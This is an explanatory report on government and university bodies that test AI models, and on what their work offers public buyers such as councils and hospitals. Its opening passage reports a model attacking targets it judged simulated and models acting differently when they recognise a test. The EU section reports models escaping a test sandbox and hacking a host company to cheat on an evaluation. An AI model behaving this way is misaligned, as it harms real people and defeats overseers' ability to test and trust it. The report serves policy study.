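In October, researchers at the institute examined this explanation by running the model in simulated copies of the original test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that it again frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. These results make an honest mistake a less convincing explanation but do not rule it out, because the model may have recognized that the copies were simulations. Järviniemi and colleagues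 found similar results in models from other developers. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that failures of alignment, in which a model does not reliably act as intended or respect its limits, contributed to the incident.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in these tests, but they also more often described the situation as a test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of the test. The answer matters to buyers because only better training would carry over to everyday use.

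Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has reasoned that it is in a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less trust when the model has noticed the test. Many tools that public institutions buy do not have this problem. A sepsis alarm, for example, applies the same formula to a patient's record whether or not it is being tested. But for an agent built on a general-purpose model, a trial on a council's past cases has an advantage over a central test with made-up cases, because ordinary casework looks less like a test.

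### What a hospital or council can use

The institute works mainly for the government. It describes its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament that the institute works with the national security community, government experts and AI companies. Developers also get free tests from specialists before release.

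Hospitals and councils benefit from the institute's work mostly as possible victims of AI-assisted attacks. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience after the Zero Energy results. The institute's incident report recommends the centre's free Early Warning service and its basic security standard, Cyber Essentials. In November, Burnham told MPs there was evidence that AI had assisted an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays most of Britain's benefits.

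Another AI Security Institute study found that the cyber abilities of two recent open models, whose files anyone can download, matched those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. If the gap stays the same, attackers could have an open model of similar ability between March and June 2027, and could remove any safeguards it has. A hospital's IT department can use this estimate to plan without running its own tests.

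The institute offers much less to an institution choosing a product. A housing officer comparing two tools for ranking applicants will find nothing in the institute's work about how either tool ranks them, even if both run on a model the institute has tested.

The institute's most useful resource for institutions that cannot test AI systems themselves is Inspect, its free software for running evaluations, which several other national institutes and independent evaluators also use. A council could use Inspect to run an AI tool on a few hundred past housing cases and score its answers. The council would still need someone to choose the cases, decide what counts as a correct answer and operate the software. Nobody has given the institute the job of writing such a test for councils to share.

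Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to help write the requirements that testing firms must meet to assess AI for public buyers, especially in critical infrastructure. Britain's national accreditation service would then certify the firms, giving public bodies a list of suppliers to choose from. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that ministers would have to widen the institute's remit, and warn that the institute must not overstretch its technical staff or take charge of introducing AI in the public sector. The government has set up an £11 million fund for innovation in private AI testing.

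A list of certified testing firms would save a council from judging the testers itself, but the council would still have to pay one. The poorest buyers would gain little unless the government also paid for the tests or bought them centrally. The institute's hundred or so specialists could not test every product used in schools and hospitals, and testing essay-marking software would make little use of their skills in cybersecurity and weapons research.

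### Joint tests with other countries

Most governments cannot afford a laboratory like Britain's, so they face a problem similar to that of small hospitals. Ten other countries have set up comparable bodies, often with British help, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Several of these bodies have tested models together.

One exercise in 2025 tested AI agents. Singapore's institute led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain's led the part on cybersecurity. In the Singapore-led part, participants tested two models as agents across nine languages. They also examined how well AI models could judge an agent's behaviour, because reading long records of what an agent has done takes people a long time.

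Language testing suits this kind of sharing particularly well, because the participants can design one set of scenarios together and each check a language that its own staff speak. A model that refuses to help with fraud in English may still help in Swahili, and a British laboratory working alone might well miss this. Kenya's government could check for it without inventing the whole test. If AI judges prove unreliable in a language, however, the government's staff will have to read the records themselves, and much of the saving will disappear.

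The organizers were more interested in how to test agents than in how the two models performed. A small country that took part therefore gained a method and some experience, but no assessment of a product its ministries might buy. Joint exercises also do not give it the early access that Britain negotiates with developers. A country that relied on Britain for warnings about new models would have received none during the 17 days in autumn 2026, and would have had even less say than Britain in when they resumed.

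## The US federal testing centre and New York's state centre

The US Department of Commerce has a centre for testing frontier models. Like Britain's institute, it works by agreement with developers and cannot compel them, but it has only about $10 million a year. On November 8, 2026, the Associated Press reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, ABC News, 2026). Two days later, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, launched a testing centre at a state university, saying that the federal government "fails to act".

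### Three names in three years

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, during the Bletchley summit, and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer.

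In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". In 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). The centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest renaming seems to have changed little else, since the first tasks on the centre's page match almost word for word those listed in 2025 by SSTI, a nonprofit that follows innovation policy, with "SI" in place of "AI".

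NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in government for testing. The centre signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, mainly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It also compares American models with those of "adversaries" and looks for hidden vulnerabilities in the adversaries' models. It is also meant to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This conflicts with its testing role, because a report of serious faults in an American model would help a foreign government argue for regulating it.

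### What the centre publishes

Many of the centre's published evaluations concern Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The centre evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The most recent evaluation on its page is of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16.

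V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 are open models, so the centre can test them without their makers' permission. It gets early access to American models only because the developers agree to it, and its agreements do not oblige it to publish anything, though it did publish joint results with the British institute on OpenAI's o1 in 2024. A county considering running a cheap Chinese model on its own computers can find a public evaluation of it, but will probably find nothing from the centre if it is choosing between two American chatbots, even if the centre has tested both.

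The centre still publishes some guidance. NIST is inviting comments until February 22, 2027 on its draft guidance for measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model helps people do things they could not do alone. The centre has also published advice on handling incidents during training and testing. Such guidance helps organizations that run their own evaluations, but an institution without testers needs evaluation results.

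The centre has an agreement with GSA to support evaluations when the government buys models for USAi, GSA's platform for giving federal agencies access to AI. This could bring test results to buyers. Because GSA also runs FedRAMP, it could then hold both a supplier's security file and evidence of how well the supplier's model performs. The arrangement would serve only federal agencies unless GSA shared the results with states and councils.

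### The executive order on frontier models

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gives the national security agencies the leading role in reviewing frontier models. Agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA) develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, and a model that qualifies becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for access and has 30 days to examine the model before the developer gives it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. These partners can use it to look for weaknesses in their own systems before attackers get the model.

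Taking part is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme will miss risks if major developers decline, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if 30 days is too short. The order did not define a covered model or provide new money. According to the Center for American Progress (2026), a left-leaning research group, the administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but did not make it public. Outsiders therefore cannot check which models the government means to review.

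The order gives the Commerce centre no clear job. NIST is one of several agencies that help the Treasury design a framework for developers to disclose their models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the reviews may build on the centre's existing evaluations. This would make sense because the centre already has agreements with developers, but the NSA has far more staff and can work with classified information.

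Developers may find it hard to refuse a voluntary review. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026) suggests that taking part may become an industry norm. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration also required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The government is evidently willing to intervene forcefully when alarmed, but if the tests are classified, the company's customers and the public cannot judge whether the intervention was right.

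The part of the order most useful to hospitals and councils directs the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to extend its tools and services to states, local authorities and critical infrastructure. This part does not involve reviewing models and, like the rest of the order, must be funded from existing budgets.

### Two readings of the White House's role

The centre has had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 its new director lost the job within days of being hired, the Associated Press reported, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also its acting director. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed. By then, OpenAI had joined calls for policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

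Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Critics see a risk of political control. A White House that wants American companies to win could ask staff to soften or withhold a finding, and an informal arrangement leaves few records for Congress or a court to examine. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". Others think that working closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Trump has set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy, and a testing centre without contact with him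 is unlikely to influence it.

The reports had stopped by August, and the former officials described the White House request as recent, so the new arrangement probably did not cause the stoppage. The dismissal in April shows that political control did not depend on the arrangement either. Britain's institute gives some support to the hopeful reading, since it has kept publishing embarrassing findings after ministers announced its move to the Prime Minister's office. But it already had a large budget and a habit of publishing. For the American centre, a critical report on a leading American model would be good evidence that the White House was not interfering with its findings. A bigger budget would show that the centre had gained standing, but it would not help a hospital if the centre reported only to officials.

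The centre's budget limits how much it can test, whoever directs it. Suppose it spent $3 million a year on computing and each evaluator cost $300,000 in pay, benefits and equipment. The remaining $7 million would pay for 23 evaluators, compared with more than 100 technical staff at the British institute. That might be enough to test a few models thoroughly each year for a few kinds of risk.

### Two Supreme Court decisions

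Congress might try to protect a public tester by making it an independent agency. For about 90 years, the usual method was to appoint commissioners for fixed terms and let the president fire them only for neglect or misconduct. The Supreme Court accepted this arrangement in 1935, in a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In March 2025, Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, without alleging neglect or misconduct, and she sued. The Court overruled its 1935 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026.

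The decision changes little for the Commerce centre, which never had this protection, but it matters for any proposal to create an AI commission. Congress can still fix the commissioners' terms and require members from both parties, but it can no longer rely on those rules to keep commissioners in office if the president dislikes a test result. It can use other safeguards, such as requiring the tester to publish its results by a deadline, send them to Congress and the White House at the same time, and preserve the underlying data. Congress can also give the work to GAO, its own investigative office. The president has always been able to fire the head of the FDA, so the agency's independence has depended instead on its career reviewers, the legal standard for approval and the possibility of lawsuits.

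Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (June 2024), federal judges decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means instead of accepting an agency's reasonable interpretation. A testing agency could therefore do less with a vague law. In that case, a federal agency had told herring fishing companies to pay up to about $700 a day for the observers on their boats, and the companies argued that no law allowed this. An AI agency that ordered developers to pay for inspectors in their laboratories would face the same argument unless Congress had written that power into law.

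If a law required tests of any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing, a developer could use a large model to produce training data for a small one, then argue that only the small model's own training counts. A court would settle the question, perhaps two years later, after a dozen more models had been released. Congress can avoid some of these disputes by expressly authorizing the agency to set and update the definition, which *Loper Bright* allows within limits. The decision also lets courts respect an agency's technical findings, such as how often a model failed a test.

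Together, the decisions make a federal testing agency easier for the president to control and, if Congress has written the law loosely, easier for companies to challenge. Neither decision restricts voluntary testing or governs a state agency's independence under state law.

A federal agency could put some distance between testers and politicians by having an outside organization run a laboratory under a long contract, as the California Institute of Technology runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes such a laboratory for the Commerce Department, mainly because a contractor can pay more than the civil service does. New PhDs who join AI companies frequently earn twice the pay limit for most government staff, and senior researchers earn at least five times the limit.

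A prototype with dozens of researchers might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The proposal compares the full version to the Software Engineering Institute, a defence-funded laboratory with about 700 staff and a budget of roughly $130 million. The president could not fire the contractor's scientists, but the department could choose what they study and decline to renew the contract. Recent laboratories of this kind took about 18 months to set up, and the leading AI companies would each release about nine models in that time. The proposed laboratory would also work mainly on standards, security and exports. It would help buyers through purchasing guidelines for federal agencies.

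### NIST's tests on hidden data

The federal programme closest to what institutions need is the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which another part of NIST, the Technology Test and Evaluation Division, launched in July 2026. It tests volunteered models on data their developers have never seen. If test questions have leaked into a model's training data, the model can score well by repeating memorised answers. To prevent this, NIST keeps the test data in a closed environment and runs the models there.

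Participants can join as data providers or model providers. A data provider supplies an original dataset that nobody else can get and a task to perform on it, and receives "careful measurements of top models". A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others on the same data. The first three tasks involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety, and NIST plans to add more.

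The first route is promising for deployers that cannot run tests. A fire service that wants AI to sort photographs of storm damage, for example, could send NIST 400 photographs with its officers' judgements and find out which models agree with the officers most often. If a model got 85% right, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 81% to 89%. That would be precise enough for many purchases, since the service could tell this model from one that scores 70%, though not reliably from one that scores 87%.

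The service would still have to collect and label the photographs, and many institutions' records lack the information a test needs, as the employment agency's did. It could also get results only for models whose developers take part. AITE is designed to test models, but councils usually buy finished products that combine a model with the supplier's own software. A supplier could submit its whole system if the rules allowed it, but would have little reason to risk a low score unless its customers insisted.

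NIST has persuaded companies to take such risks before. It has tested face recognition software since 2000, running developers' programs on photographs it keeps private and publishing the results under each developer's name. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), by Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, covered 189 programs from 99 developers. When checking whether two photographs showed the same person, many programs wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. The rates differed greatly between programs, so a police department could use the results to avoid the worst ones. Developers submit their software because buyers look at the rankings. AITE would need a similar reputation, which states and hospital groups could help build by asking suppliers for an AITE score.

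### Proposals for compulsory testing

In early May 2026 the New York Times reported that Trump was considering a government veto over the release of new AI models. Ross Marchand of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a group that campaigns for lower taxes and less regulation, opposed the veto in a Washington Examiner article, *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026). He expects officials to refuse useful products because they would be blamed for a harmful one. He writes that an AI service that gives medical or legal advice might never pass because it would upset professional licensing boards.

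Marchand's evidence comes from the FDA, which approves about as many new drugs a year as it did a decade ago, even though companies are testing more of them. This could show excessive caution, but it could also mean that many of the extra drugs are still in trials or do not work. His objection applies most strongly to a broad judgement of whether a model is good for society. A review limited to a narrower question, such as whether a model helps people carry out cyberattacks, would give officials fewer grounds for refusal, though it could still cause delay.

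The administration chose a weaker measure. Trump had planned to sign an executive order on May 21 but held off over concerns that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Taft reports that the review period shrank from 90 days to 30 before Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June.

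Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had proposed compulsory tests in September 2025. Under their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the Department of Energy would test any system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have to hand over material such as code, training data and the model itself on request. Anyone who released a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill does not itself require systems to pass the tests before release, but the program would give Congress evidence for deciding whether to let the government block releases.

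Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles for AI regulation in October 2026. Under these, NIST would set standards for frontier models, and government and outside groups would test the models continuously. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) quotes a committee aide on how government and outside groups might divide the work. Tests for help with biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, while an outside group could examine whether agents deceive their operators or escape their test environments. The aide said negotiators would settle the penalties later, and that these could be civil or criminal. Of these proposals, Cantwell's offers local institutions the most, because it also addresses AI in "consequential decisions" and federal help for local governments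 to protect essential services.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined another plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November. Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block training it considered too risky. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called the plan "regulatory capture". Anthropic could afford to comply more easily than a small competitor could, but it would also be among the first companies whose training the government could stop.

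| Proposal | Who tests | What triggers a test | Penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto considered in May 2026 | Federal government | Planned release of a new model | No release without approval | The administration chose voluntary review |
| Executive Order 14409 | Agencies led by the NSA | Cyber capabilities on a classified benchmark | None for declining | In force, framework unpublished |
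| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Department of Energy | Training above 10²⁶ operations | At least $1 million a day | Not law |
| Cantwell's framework | Government and outside groups | Being a frontier model under NIST's standards | Undecided | Principles without legal text |
| Amodei's outline | Outside testers, some inside the laboratories | Frontier development, with a wait after a large advance | The government could block training | Outline only |

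Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which puts Cantwell in line to chair the committee in January. Bills that Congress has not passed by then will lapse, including Hawley and Blumenthal's and one by the Republican senator Todd Young, which Cantwell co-sponsors. Young's bill would give NIST's centre a basis in law and have it develop voluntary testing standards. The sponsors can reintroduce their bills, but most bills need some Republican votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto them. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chair until January, has said he would like "independent judges" to play a role in AI safety, and some bills would license private verifiers to do this.

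Congress could improve matters sooner by using its yearly spending bills to raise the Commerce centre's budget and require it to publish results. Neither change would require giving the centre new power over developers. A spending bill also needs the president's signature, but Trump would have to reject the whole bill to block these changes.

None of the triggers in the table would have applied to Michigan's fraud detector, which needed far less computing power than a frontier model. The Congressional Research Service mentions one bill that comes closer to covering such a system, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act. It would require algorithms used in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care to be evaluated before release.

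### New York's centre at Binghamton

The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research belongs to Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY). Governor Hochul announced its funding in January 2026 and its launch on November 10. Its funding is a $30 million gift from donors led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg, and $25 million from SUNY, according to SUNY's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation’s First Independent AI Research Center* (2026). Spread over five years, the $55 million would come to $11 million a year, slightly more than the federal centre gets. But SUNY's share is capital funding, which normally pays for buildings and equipment, so salaries would have to come from the gift, research grants or later state budgets.

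The centre plans to bring together more than 80 researchers from colleges and institutes across the state. Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech and Jeannette Wing of Columbia University lead it for now. Many of the researchers will presumably keep their posts elsewhere and work for the centre part-time, so their number is not comparable with the staff of a government laboratory. This arrangement is a cheap way to get expertise that the civil service cannot afford, but it may suit research better than testing a new model in the two weeks before its release.

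The centre will use Empire AI, a $500 million partnership between the state, universities and private donors, for its computing. Academics can rarely get this much computing power, and it would let the centre run large open models and examine their inner workings. It helps less with closed models, which run on their developers' own computers. Secunda also chairs Empire AI's board, so the centre depends on him for much of its money and partly for its computing. This conflict of interest is milder than the hospital laboratories' because he does not run a frontier AI company.

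SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026) promises independent tests of frontier systems, and Hochul said that the stakes were too high "to simply take AI companies at their word". New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large frontier developers to register, publish safety frameworks, report incidents and help pay for oversight, but not to give the centre their models. The centre can test open models and buy access to released ones like any customer, but it would need the developers' consent for early access, as the British and federal testers do.

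The state's enforcement powers lie with other bodies. The RAISE Act created what is now the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) in the Department of Financial Services, and the office can make rules under the law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers must report critical safety incidents to DIGIT within 72 hours, and it will publish yearly reports on the safety of frontier models. DIGIT hired its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). It opened its registration portal on the day the Binghamton centre launched.

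DIGIT can fine developers for certain failures to disclose information or pay their share of the costs. The attorney general can sue large developers for other violations, including false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. On November 17, Attorney General Letitia James announced a new unit for such cases, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

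The centre could supply evidence to both. The launch announcement says that its researchers will evaluate developers' safety frameworks as well as their systems. If a company stated that its safeguards blocked help with biological weapons and the centre's testers easily got past them, the attorney general would have grounds to investigate. Developers must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, which gives them a modest reason to grant the centre access. As with the FDA, one body would produce the evidence and another would judge it, but the producer would be a university instead of the company. This would work only if DIGIT and the centre agreed on what to test and how to share results, and if DIGIT hired people who could understand the results.

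The federal government may try to block the state's law. A White House official told Newsday that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation", and the Trump administration has a task force to challenge such laws in court. If a challenge succeeded, or if Congress overrode state rules, DIGIT could lose its duties and its fee income. The Binghamton centre could probably keep testing, because it does research and does not give developers orders.

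In January Hochul said that the centre's work would build confidence in AI "particularly in public sector applications". The November launch focused more on frontier systems. SUNY could keep the earlier promise without anyone's permission, because it uses AI on a large scale across its five hospitals and 64 campuses. If the centre tested the AI tools they buy and published the results, a county hospital elsewhere in the state could use those results when choosing its own tools.

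## The EU AI Office and Europe's public testing facilities

The EU's AI Office has powers that the British and American testers lack. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose AI model, require access to the model for testing, and tell the developer to take the model off the European market. It can fine developers that refuse. By early December it had sent many questions but had not announced any tests under these powers. The EU's rules for the narrower systems that schools and councils buy rely mostly on developers checking their own products, and in July the EU postponed those rules until at least December 2027.

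### Models on one track, systems on the other

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI models and AI systems separately. The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), supervises developers of general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations carries such risks.

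The other track covers high-risk systems. Some of these are products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Others are intended for sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as marking exams, sorting job applications and deciding who receives benefits. A European version of Michigan's MiDAS would fall under Annex III. National market surveillance authorities, the kind of office that removes unsafe toys from shops, supervise most high-risk systems.

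A single purchase can involve both tracks. Suppose a small company uses an OpenAI model to build a tool that ranks housing applicants, then sells the tool to a council. The AI Office supervises OpenAI, while the national authority supervises the small company and the council. If OpenAI had built the tool, the Office would supervise both the tool and the model. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, makes the Office the sole supervisor of most systems whose developer also made the underlying model. The exceptions include medical devices and AI used by courts. If a national authority suspects that a system supervised by the Office breaks the law, it can ask the Office to step in, and the Office has four months to say whether it will.

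### What the Office can demand

The European Commission says its first tool of choice is informal "technical compliance dialogues" between the Office and developers, and that it may use formal powers where these talks fall short. The first formal step is a request for documents or information under Article 91.

The European Commission's text of *Article 92* allows the Office to evaluate a model in two situations: when a developer's answers are not enough to judge whether it complies with the Act, or when the Office is investigating a systemic risk. The Office must first consult a board of representatives from the member countries. Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But Article 92 does not let the Office automatically evaluate each new model, so a developer with satisfactory paperwork may never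 have its model tested.

When the Office does test a model, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August 10, lets the Commission demand the source code, the model's weights (its parameters) and as much access as the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of the testers' activity, which helps keep the test questions out of the next model's training data.

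The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. It has to consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. The rule guards against the conflict of interest in FedRAMP, where suppliers paid their own assessors, but it also reduces the already small number of available experts.

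Under *Article 93*, the Commission can then request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request that a developer reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. The article doesn't set this condition for a recall, which need only be "necessary and appropriate", though a court would presumably expect strong evidence. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the developer's promises binding.

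The implementing regulation allows the Commission to keep a model off the market in an emergency, based on an initial finding that the developer has broken the law. This is the closest the EU comes to the FDA's power to refuse a drug. A developer might well challenge such an order in court, because Articles 92 and 93 do not mention emergency measures.

The Commission can fine a developer that refuses any of these requests. Article 101 sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

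The Office can also act on warnings from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts recruited by the European Commission. Article 90, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, lets the panel send a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. An alert allows the Office to use its powers but does not oblige it to. National governments can also consult the panel's experts, and may have to pay for their time.

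| Power | Available since | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel's alerts (Article 90) | August 2, 2026 | None announced |
| Requests for information (Article 91) | August 2, 2026 | Sent to more than 30 developers |
| Evaluations (Article 92) | August 2, 2026, with detailed rules from August 10 | None announced |
| Risk reduction, restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | August 2, 2026 | None announced |
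| Fines (Article 101) | August 2, 2026 | None announced |

### Four months of questions

In July 2026, shortly before the powers took effect, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They did it to cheat on the evaluation they were taking, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

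The Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Some concerned safety, and others copyright and transparency, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026). Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their extra duties. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

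On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. Regnier also said that "the AI Act is fully enforced", although the duties for high-risk systems were still more than a year from taking effect.

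In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarizes these questions and an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The letter urges the EU to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, removal from the market and fines.

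The Office may be taking the steps in order, since it can test a model for compliance only after finding the developer's answers insufficient. But it could have opened an evaluation of systemic risk without waiting for those answers, and the summer's incidents gave it grounds to consider one. A shortage of staff may also explain the delay.

### A small team for a large job

The unit that uses these powers had 36 people in July 2026, according to Stan. That is about one for each developer that received a request, and roughly a third of the number of technical staff at the British institute. Lawyers and other specialists elsewhere in the Office share the work. When the Commission set up the Office in 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff in total, but many of them do other work, such as promoting the use of AI in European industry.

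The Office buys some of its testing expertise. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million in total to evaluate risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI. The British institute spends about that much in six or seven weeks. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

The open letter argues that the most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves, and that the EU needs the capacity to verify those reports, for example on computing use and test results. Strong legal powers do little to provide this capacity, because an office that can demand a model's weights still needs people who can run the model, design a test that is new to it and recognize a misleading result. Britain has more people with these skills but fewer legal powers.

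The July regulation requires the Office to have "adequate resources", but leaves the amount to the EU's ordinary budget negotiations. The Office charges developers no regular fee. If it finds that the developer of a system it supervises has broken the law, it can recover the cost of that case. Fines go into the EU's general budget, so the Office gains nothing from fining more companies, but it also lacks the steady income that lets the FDA hire thousands of drug reviewers. A modest yearly fee from developers of the largest models could pay for more testers, though it would bring the industry into discussions about the Office's budget, as fees did at the FDA.

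### Who checks the high-risk systems

For most uses in Annex III, the developer assesses its own system. The developer compiles technical documentation, tests the system against the Act's requirements, signs a declaration that the system complies and applies the European CE mark. Nobody outside the company has to look at the documentation before the system goes on sale. An essay-marking tool or a benefits system could therefore carry the same mark as a pacemaker after a much weaker check.

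Some systems have to go to a notified body, an organization that a national authority has designated to assess products. Most notified bodies are private companies, and the developer normally chooses one and pays it. Among the systems listed in Annex III, the AI Act requires this only for biometric ones, such as face recognition. Even then, the developer can skip the notified body if it has applied official technical standards that cover all the requirements. Medical devices and other regulated products follow their own safety laws, which often require a notified body and usually would for a sepsis alarm.

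The EU has made an exception to the rule that developers choose their assessor. When a high-risk system under the AI Office's supervision needs an outside assessment, the developer applies to the Commission, which assigns the work to a notified body. The developer still pays the body directly but can no longer choose a lenient one. The exception will cover few products because the Office does not supervise medical devices. Most will be biometric systems from companies that also built the underlying model.

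There may also be too few notified bodies. According to the July regulation, countries have been slow to set up the system for assessing products. To speed this up, the regulation lets bodies that already assess medical devices and similar products apply once for both roles. If they meet certain conditions, these bodies may also assess the AI in such products straight away, but they must apply for full designation by January 28, 2028. Each applicant has to state which technologies it can assess, from systems based on fixed rules to generative AI and agents. A company that has mainly inspected devices such as infusion pumps may struggle to find staff who can assess agents.

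In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines in its medical device law because of a similar shortage, in which notified bodies could not certify products fast enough. If the same happened with AI, a hospital might wait longer for a useful tool, or the EU might postpone the rules again.

### The new timetable

The Digital Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the duties for Annex III systems were due to begin. It explains that the technical standards were late, many countries had not set up their supervisory authorities, and compliance would have cost more than expected.

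| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for Annex III uses, such as exam marking and benefits | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
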